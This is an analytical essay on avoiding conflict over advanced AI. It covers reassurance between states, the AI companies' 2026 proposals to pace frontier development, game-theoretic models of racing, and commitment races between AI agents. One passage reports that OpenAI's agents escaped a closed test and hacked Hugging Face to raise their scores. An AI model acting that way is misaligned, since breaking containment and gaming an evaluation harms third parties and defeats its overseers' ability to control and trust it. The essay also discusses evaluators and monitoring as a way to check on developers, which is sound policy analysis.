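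Cold War deterrence required weapons that could survive an attack and cities that remained vulnerable to one. Nuclear strategy is therefore a precedent for protecting data centres if they are more like missile silos, and for leaving them vulnerable if they are more like cities. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, protecting both sides' data centres would also protect a bid for dominance. If no state is likely to gain such a lead, protection looks safer, because fewer governments would think an early attack worthwhile. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

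## The case for reassuring rivals

A government that attacked a rival's AI project would most likely do so because it feared what the rival could do with the finished system. MAIM relies on that fear to hold everyone back. Other writers see the fear as the main danger and want to reduce it through reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one will not attack or exploit it if it holds back.

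Schelling treated reassurance as half of every threat, because a threat works only on someone who expects to be spared if they comply. When he threatened to get mad at one of his children, another would sometimes point out that Daddy was mad already, and the threat had no effect. The same failure between nuclear powers could start a war, because an enemy who expects to be attacked no matter what has more reason to strike first.

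Around 1960 this point grew into a theory of arms control, which Schelling and another strategist, Morton Halperin, set out in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Its fundamental claim, according to the political scientist Robert Jervis in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, was that even hostile states almost always share some interests in military policy. Schelling and Halperin thought the worst feature of the weapons of their day was the advantage they gave to whoever struck first. Both sides would be safer if they gave up some of that advantage.

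In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that such cooperation does not require trust. Ancient despots who hated each other had kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking from the same glass. A modern government could build nuclear forces that were good at surviving an attack and retaliating, but visibly poor at starting a war. It could begin alone and continue only while its rival did something comparable. His example was the pause in nuclear testing at the time, which rested on no formal agreement. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so this kind of restraint can also end without any formal step.

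### What the United States would promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it seemed likely to build powerful AI well before them. The paper uses "trampling" to mean exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a government that feared it might still start a preventive war.

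Patell and Guest propose that the United States show that it would not trample its adversaries even if it easily could. It could still build the AI and keep its lead. They think this would serve the country's own interests, since a war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They address the government more than the AI companies, because it could buy the companies' technology and because rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to the power of the American state.

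Patell and Guest claim only that restraint is worth weighing against other strategies. They complain that Hendrycks and Khoja ruled out trust between rivals without considering whether a state could deliberately build it.

### A promise made before the balance shifts

The United States would have to make this promise while other states could still hurt it, and keep it when they no longer could. Governments usually keep promises partly because voters, allies or enemies can punish them if they don't. A state that dominated the world might have little to fear from any of these groups. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which new leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

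Their model shows why a gesture may not reassure a rival even when it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 10 units of harm, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 units to make a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 110, since it would avoid the war and also get its chance to dominate. It can therefore match any gesture a restrained government would make, so the rival can't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces.

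If the United States instead faces a penalty only for breaking its promise, and the penalty is greater than 100, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces. This fits Schelling's view that enemies can cooperate without trust. It is difficult, however, to find a penalty that is large enough and that a dominant state could not evade. If AI brings enormous economic growth, even a sum that seems ruinous today may become trivial.

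### Declarations and costlier measures

Schelling wrote that a country can neither make a genuine commitment nor get out of one by words alone. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the United Nations Charter and elsewhere, so a new declaration would add little by itself. Patell and Guest still see a use for regular diplomacy, which would give rivals fresh evidence about American aims and help Washington learn whether they found its assurances convincing. Most of their other measures would make the promise harder to break or increase the penalty for breaking it.

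| Measure | What would hold the United States to it | How it might escape once dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Loss of reputation | Stop caring about its reputation |
| Respect for sovereignty written into the rules that AI models are trained to follow | The models may refuse to help | Change the rules or train other models |
| A duty to consult Congress before a first strike | Delay and political opposition | Win Congress over or use a loophole |
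| AI chips kept in another country | The host can seize or destroy them | Take them back or build more |
| Weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | The weapons stay locked | Deceive their sensors or build other weapons |
| Automatic disabling of key assets after a first strike | The punishment needs no further decision | Tamper with the trigger or build replacements |

Legal limits would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation with Congress over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Announcing special rules for such weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that they were nearly ready.

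The last three measures in the table are more speculative. The United States could still use chips held abroad through remote access, so it might accept leaving them there indefinitely. To recover them by force, it would have to attack both the host country and its rival at the same time. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its own location, which is easier than determining who attacked first. The nearest precedent for automatic punishment is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. But an automatic system might also punish the United States after a false alarm, or after a rival faked the evidence.

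A still stronger guarantee would be to build only AI that could not or would not help trample rivals. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would also have to check that the United States had no secret systems, and that the permitted ones would not help build unrestricted successors. Even AI that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons.

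A dominant state is therefore least likely to accept the measures that would bind it most tightly. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up so much of its sovereignty, and they are not sure it should. They hope several weaker measures together might be enough. This is plausible if each closes a loophole in another, but a state that could safely ignore all of them would gain little credibility by adding more.

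Schelling suggested another remedy when he considered how a nuclear war might end in a conditional surrender. The loser might have to keep some retaliatory weapons, because major powers have no other way to enforce each other's promises. For AI, this implies that the most convincing assurance would leave rivals able to retaliate. Patell and Guest exclude a balance of power from their proposal because they want to know what a state could promise after gaining a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would remove the enforcement that Schelling thought necessary.

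### How a rival's uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest expect the problem to be easier in practice, because rivals will not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would want to abuse it. Suppose a rival would lose 10 in a preventive war and 100 if the United States gained a decisive advantage and abused it. The rival does better to wait as long as the chance of that abuse is below 10 per cent. If it were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, it would have to be more than 90 per cent confident of American restraint. If it put the chance of such an advantage at 20 per cent, it would only have to think restraint more likely than not. Weak measures to reassure it could then be enough to prevent a war. If the rival expected to catch up, the American promise of restraint would also only have to last until then.

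This help may disappear as AI improves. If the rival came to believe that the United States had an 80 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, it would have to be more than 87.5 per cent confident of American restraint. The United States would need stronger measures to reassure the rival just as its growing power made the existing ones less convincing.

Uncertainty can also make rivals more afraid. Schelling imagined two countries that each felt safe unless the other had twice as many missiles. If they knew each other's numbers, both could stop at a modest level. Otherwise, each might keep building for fear of falling behind. A rival may be calmer if it is unsure whether anyone can dominate the world with AI, but more afraid if it is unsure how far ahead the leader is. A state that wants to reassure its rival therefore has reason to reveal something about its progress, although this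 may help the rival catch up.

### Mutual restraint as an alternative to MAIM

While Patell and Guest are mainly concerned with what a state would do after winning the race, Mazarr wants to make the race itself less dangerous. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the reverse of MAIM. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, therefore adds better intelligence on rivals' progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which means making data centres harder to find and destroy and ensuring that a country could still retaliate after an attack. Mazarr argues that the Cold War didn't become a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, so he thinks a doctrine that relies on pre-emptive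 attacks draws the wrong lesson from it.

Resilience has the advantage of not depending on the rival's good faith. But Mazarr's strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. A country might lead in one field and lag in another, and its discoveries would take years to become useful products or weapons. In that case, there would be no single moment when a country could achieve total dominance. Mazarr accepts that a sharp threshold could change both governments' calculations. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect might be such a threshold.

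### Holding back from the race

*Against racing to AGI* goes further, arguing that states should not race at all, even if they care only about their own interests. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma that advocates of racing usually have in mind and changes the payoffs in three steps. The table gives the payoffs for one of two states, both in the same position.

| Step | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
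|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change reflects the dangers of haste. If AI advances twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Even if they learn to make AI do what its developers intend, someone could still misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war. The second change reflects doubts about whether leading in AI would bring dominance. Rivals may steal the leader's models, and very rapid progress may cause the leader to lose control of its AI, in which case no state dominates. The third change adds what states could gain from joint safety research and enforceable agreements, including a lower risk of war.

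The last row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Each state now does best by holding back if the other does too. If *q* is the chance that the other holds back, the average payoff is 5*q* for holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing, so holding back is better when *q* is above one third. This threshold is only an illustration, because the numbers only rank the outcomes. Still, reassurance could lead a state that would otherwise race out of fear to hold back, by convincing it that its rival probably will too.

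The final step matters most to the argument. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the other state does. The conclusion therefore depends on cooperation bringing real benefits and on states being able to detect and punish cheating.

The argument also depends on how the rival responds. A state that races gives its rival a reason to race, so the belief that a race is inevitable can cause one. *Against racing to AGI* pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models openly. This was reasonable evidence that no all-out race between states had begun, but governments can change such policies quickly. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

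### The fear of inviting exploitation

Hawks reply that restraint by one side gives the other a chance to pull ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake in a race with China. On this view, the 0 in the table, the payoff for holding back alone, matters more than the other payoffs because a state that receives it may never recover.

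History supports both the hawks and their critics. Jervis contrasted 1914, when threats and insecurity helped cause war, with 1939, when war followed a British policy of conciliation. He noted that Schelling himself stressed reassurance in his work on arms control and the danger of looking weak in his work on deterrence. Whether threats or conciliation is more dangerous depends largely on what the rival wants. Jervis also observed that arms control made unprecedented progress only when the Soviet Union became more liberal under Mikhail Gorbachev, which suggests that reassurance works best with a government that has already become less hostile.

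The objection is strongest against slowing down alone. It is weaker against a promise not to trample anyone, because the United States could make that promise without giving up its lead. Such a promise could still weaken its protection of allies. If American weapons worked only after an attack on the United States, they could not defend Taiwan or Japan. If they could also defend allies, a rival might fear that the United States would use an ally's defence as a pretext. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as the defence of another country.

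Schelling's answer to the risk of exploitation was to make restraint conditional on the rival's restraint. This limits a state's losses if it can detect cheating and catch up in time. A country that resumed nuclear tests a few months after its rival lost little. If a few months' lead in AI could become permanent, a state that held back might discover the cheating too late to catch up.

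## The case for a coordinated slowdown

In 2026 several frontier AI companies proposed conditional restraint of this kind for themselves. They say that development should slow down, that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, and that each would slow down if the others did. Nobody would have to threaten sabotage, but each company would have to believe that its rivals were slowing down too and would need some way to check.

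### What the companies offered in 2026

*When AI builds itself*, a June post by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that the company's model, Claude, was now writing more than 80 per cent of the code going into the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, and they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. If developers could reliably check on each other, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

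This is close to a conditional commitment, but "we expect" is only a forecast, and Anthropic would lose little by failing to act on it. No one can meet the condition yet, because the means of checking do not exist. Favaro and Clark named no verifier and explained why verification would be hard. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly kept training while others paused could take the lead. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

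OpenAI followed within days. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported on a memo by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. They wanted an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed". Such an organisation might serve as a verifier, but the phrase "when needed" leaves the condition for slowing down almost entirely open.

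In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work keeps up. The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score better on the test. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the full text. The letter makes no promises, but it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which Anthropic's offer in June had lacked. Peter Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

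OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By a rough count that Mowshowitz quoted, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed it, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

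- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to verify them.

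Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The limits on speed depended on other companies accepting them. The slowdown was also capped, because Amodei did not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China.

Other chief executives responded within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three said how much his company would slow down or what a rival would have to do first. Altman did promise to admit evaluators as well and, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before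 acting on safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlined a law instead. The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and it would pace frontier development. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had by then begun working with evaluators. In June, the company would have needed to see its rivals slow down before doing so itself. A law would apply to all American companies at once and would not depend on whether a company can bind itself.

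### Two firms and a common danger

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models whether companies could hold each other back without a law. It takes Schelling's idea that rivals who share an interest in avoiding disaster may restrain each other, and applies it to firms that care only about profit.

In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold represents how much capability safety researchers and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

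Disaster can strike at any moment, but only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold and may rise further as the gap between them widens. A pause removes the danger only once the threshold has caught up with the frontier. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

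Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profits at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. If both stay on the threshold by moving at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger.

Firms value later profits less, at a discount rate *r*. If they start level on the threshold, each unit of current profit is worth the following to a firm:

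- if both pace: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- if both race: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual hazard, which may be rising. Pacing together is better than racing together when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing.

A firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival, because it gives up its own growth but still suffers from its rival's. The danger depends only on the frontier, so the leader can keep everyone safe by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. If the rival never stops racing, slowing down alone is worthwhile only when λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

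When the hazard is below the lower of these two cutoffs, the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them on the threshold. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the situation is not.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The table applies their formulas to three levels of effective hazard. In the last two columns, one firm starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and stays there until its rival catches up. All values are per unit of the firm's current profit.

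| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace from a tie | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

With a hazard of 0.3, the leader does best by racing, whatever it expects to happen later. With a hazard of 1.2, it gains by slowing down even if the race will resume. With a hazard of 0.9, slowing down is better than racing only if the rival will later slow down too.

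The lower cutoff is high enough to cast doubt on the hope that self-interest will keep companies safe. If racing added 20 percentage points a year to profit growth, the two firms would prefer to pace only when the hazard from racing exceeded 20 per cent a year. They tolerate so much danger because a disaster costs them only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Some executives no doubt do, but a government could not safely assume that they give it enough weight.

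### A problem of expectations

Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' situation a Prisoner's Dilemma because any company that slows down alone risks defeat. A company in the middle row of the table runs the same risk, but it would slow down willingly if it were sure its rivals would too, whereas a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have to be forced.

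The companies' offers to slow down if others do the same make most sense in this middle region. In Schelling's terms, a firm there that says it will race if its rival races is giving a warning, since it would want to race in that case anyway. It will also want to keep its promise to pace if its rival paces, so neither firm has to bind itself in advance. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple rule can be enough, in which both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever once either has raced. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this rule works exactly when pacing together is at least as good for them as racing together.

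Like the separated couple in Schelling's department store, the firms need confidence in each other. *Against racing to AGI* reached a similar position with its stag hunt, but only after adding other benefits of cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the shared danger is enough by itself. Their firms can also watch each other and respond. In some earlier models of AI races, such as one that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, each developer chooses only once, so none can make its restraint depend on what a rival does next.

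A leader may need only modest confidence in its rival to justify slowing down. Suppose the leader in the middle row thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will pace once it has caught up. Slowing down is then worth 0.370*q* + 0.340(1 − *q*), which is better than the 0.345 from racing when *q* is above about 17 per cent. This threshold depends on the numbers in the example.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it has caught up. The leader therefore loses its advantage before it can tell from the rival's behavior whether the rival intends to cooperate.

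Public statements could help here. The September endorsements were suited to this because the heads of four rival companies publicly took the same position on the same day, so each knew that the others had seen it. But a company that meant to keep racing would have reason to make the same statement, since it would profit if its rivals slowed down. Admitting evaluators is better evidence of a company's intentions, because it would be awkward for a company secretly planning to race.

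The companies also have to agree roughly on how great the danger is. If one firm thinks the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.3, the second will race even if it is certain the first will pace. In the model both firms can see the safety threshold, but real companies have no agreed measure of how much capability is safe. Berkowitz remarked that the companies had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" means. Even companies that all want to pace need a stopping place that each expects the others to recognise.

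They may also act too late. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the firms in the model do not pause even in the pacing equilibrium, because they would lose too much growth while waiting and remain in danger throughout. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". This seems to describe a frontier near the threshold. Nate Soares of MIRI was less hopeful, and criticised the employees' letter for suggesting that security measures and oversight could contain AI that improves itself. If he is right, *g* is close to zero for the most dangerous systems, and pacing them would mean almost stopping.

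### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far they have got. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag, *L*, before a firm's new capability affects profits and danger and becomes visible to its rival. A firm that secretly stops pacing can therefore build up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it will not close the gap.

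The lag makes no difference when the hazard is low, since the firms would race anyway, or when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, since pacing survives any lag. In the middle region, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the maximum is about 0.61 units of time, in which the profits of two racing firms would grow by 84 per cent. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09 units, in which profits would grow by 9 per cent. Firms that expect only a moderate danger can therefore keep pacing only if they see each other's progress almost immediately.

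Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, and they suggest using embedded evaluators to do so. Amodei's first step, admitting such evaluators, therefore serves a strategic purpose. It makes it harder for Anthropic to race in secret, which gives rivals more reason to believe the company. Anthropic gains no similar assurance about its rivals unless they also admit evaluators. The evaluators would also have to report the capabilities of unreleased models to someone who could inform the other companies. Reporting only safety incidents would do little to shorten the delay before rivals learn of a company's progress.

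Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) pointed out that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the model, companies can do without a regulator because if one cheats, its rival punishes it by starting to race. But that punishment endangers everybody, including people who own no part of either company. A fine, or an order to stop training, would be a much safer deterrent.

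### Whether companies could simply slow down

David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were only seeking rules that favoured them. In June he had similarly complained that Anthropic was warning of disaster while racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of wanting people to discuss an option that it didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business.

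Favaro and Clark had already given Anthropic's answer, which was that one company could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who was in front. The model partly supports this. If the leader slows down alone in the middle region and the race then resumes, it earns less than if it had never slowed down. If the firm behind slows down alone, the danger doesn't fall, because the leader sets the frontier.

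By the same reasoning, however, the leader has some responsibility, since it is the one firm that can reduce the danger on its own. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. If so, it was best placed to slow down first. It could do this for a limited time and continue only if others followed, as Schelling had suggested for arms control. In the example, the leader loses only about 1.5 per cent of its value if it slows down and the rival does not.

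OpenAI has shown that a company can stop some work on its own. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced it to pause model training, and he later put off the company's public share offering, saying it had too much safety work to do. Karpf noted that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's offering. These choices are better evidence of what the companies are willing to give up than their essays are. But a company that stops briefly for its own emergency may still be unwilling to stay behind its rivals.

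### Whether China would wait

Critics also object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei largely accepts this, so he would limit any slowdown among democracies to the length of the American lead.

Pacing without China can gain only as much time as the lead itself. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China catches up after a year, and American AI is then six months behind where it would otherwise have been. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts two years, but the total delay is still six months. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

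Anthropic supports stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which might lengthen the US lead, but it also wants talks with China. Amodei thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach, followed by testing models before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other. If both countries slowed down equally, neither would lose its relative position.

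The Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, which seems right. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China as well as to firms, but governments hide more from each other than companies do and have no evaluators to share. If the model does apply, China could still pace its development later even though it is trying to catch up now, but its current effort gives no reason to expect that. Governments would have to create that expectation by reassuring each other.

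### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

A company that is ahead has an obvious reason to want everyone else to slow down. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse", but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but denied that the industry could be trusted to restrain itself.

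A slowdown could well benefit the leading companies and still be necessary. In the middle row of the table, pacing raises each firm's value from 0.345 to 0.400, and the firms keep to it because of that gain. The fact that companies would profit therefore doesn't show whether the danger is real or they invented it, since companies can also profit from restricting competition when there is no danger. Two firms that each promise to keep prices high as long as the other does are using the same strategy as two firms that promise to pace.

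The model leaves out customers and new companies trying to enter the market, so it cannot show how much the public would lose. An agreement would be harder to abuse than a general exemption from antitrust law if it covered only the speed of frontier development, left prices and smaller developers alone, and had outsiders check compliance. Altman's remark that OpenAI could act on safety without an exemption is a reason to keep any exemption narrow.

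It would also be unwise to let the companies choose the limit themselves. Fudenberg and Koh found that, for some parameter values in their model, two cooperating firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing on it. Each firm accepts the danger from the other's turn in exchange for its own turn.

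## The view that AI agents will themselves bargain and commit

The parties to these proposals are companies and governments, but AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision) may also come to bargain with one another. They might negotiate over a legal settlement, the use of a data centre, or the rules for a successor that two companies train together. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) uses "bargaining" as broadly as Schelling did, for any attempt to settle a dispute over resources. Anthony DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Researchers in this tradition think AI agents may be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can, which could help them cooperate or commit them to conflict.

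### The race to commit first

Schelling thought that people have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. An AI agent that can rewrite its own code might have one. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that such agents could get into a commitment race, in which each tries to commit first so that the others have to adapt.

The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists and describes them as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will give in themselves if resisting would be worse, even when the other side created the danger on purpose. Concern for reputation limits this behavior among people. A child, for example, may refuse to hand over lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo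 expects reputation to matter less when the stakes are very high, or when an agent doesn't expect to meet many others that could bully it.

Suppose two AI agents, Alice and Bob, are dividing 100 units of some resource, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. If Alice learns that Bob has irrevocably demanded 70, she does best to ask for 30. If Bob can predict this, he has a reason to demand 70. But if Alice commits to 70 without looking at what Bob has done, and Bob learns this before he commits, he does best to ask for 30. The advantage therefore depends more on what each agent knew about the other when it committed than on which agent committed earlier.

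Thinking longer usually improves decisions, but it can therefore hurt an agent that works out what the other has committed to, because a consequentialist will then adapt to that commitment. Both agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, yet each gains by committing early, while it still knows little. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, though she had no way to bind herself to do it.

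Two hasty commitments can produce a disaster even if both agents mean only to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they define a fair share differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose there are 90 computers to divide, and Alice can use all of them but Bob can use only 45. The Nash solution gives them 45 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 60 and Bob 30, two thirds of what each could use. If Alice insists on 60 and Bob on 45, their demands total 105, and each sees the other as the bully.

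### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky replied that only agents that behave foolishly when someone else seems committed would get into such races. He said that if someone demanded $6 out of $10, and both would get nothing unless he agreed, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, because he considers $5 fair. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the demand earlier would not help. This is a version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, with the risk set just high enough to make demanding more than a fair share unprofitable.

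Kokotajlo largely agreed that truly rational agents would cope. He was less sure that people would build such agents, since under standard accounts of rationality an agent should make the best reply to whatever its opponent does. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that anyone knew how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

The rule also works less well when the parties honestly disagree about what is fair. If Bob applies it to Alice's demand for 60 computers, he accepts slightly less than 75 per cent of the time, because 45 is 75 per cent of 60. That is much better than certain war, but it leaves about a one-in-four chance of failure even though both agents meant to be fair.

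Another answer is that the greedy party can use the same reasoning. Yudkowsky's policy works by making the other side adapt to it. A greedy agent could commit to punishing anyone who uses such a policy, hoping to make them adapt instead. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984, between people known always to carry out their threats and people known always to ignore them. Ignoring threats is a good defence, since nobody gains by threatening someone who is sure to ignore it. But in Parfit's story the threatener forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow up both of them over a coconut. The other person ignores the threat, the threatener carries it out, and both die.

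Yudkowsky shows convincingly that a capable agent need not give in to whoever commits first. It is less clear that capable agents would all settle on compatible policies. AI systems that learn to bargain from people may also copy their mistakes.

### Programs that read each other

AI agents might escape the race if they could make their commitments depend on each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how this could work in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them and can read the other player's program first. Both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect."

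The two programs match, so both players get 3. If Bob hands in anything else, Alice's program defects, and Bob gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The programs make "I will cooperate if you will" precise, and neither player has to go first.

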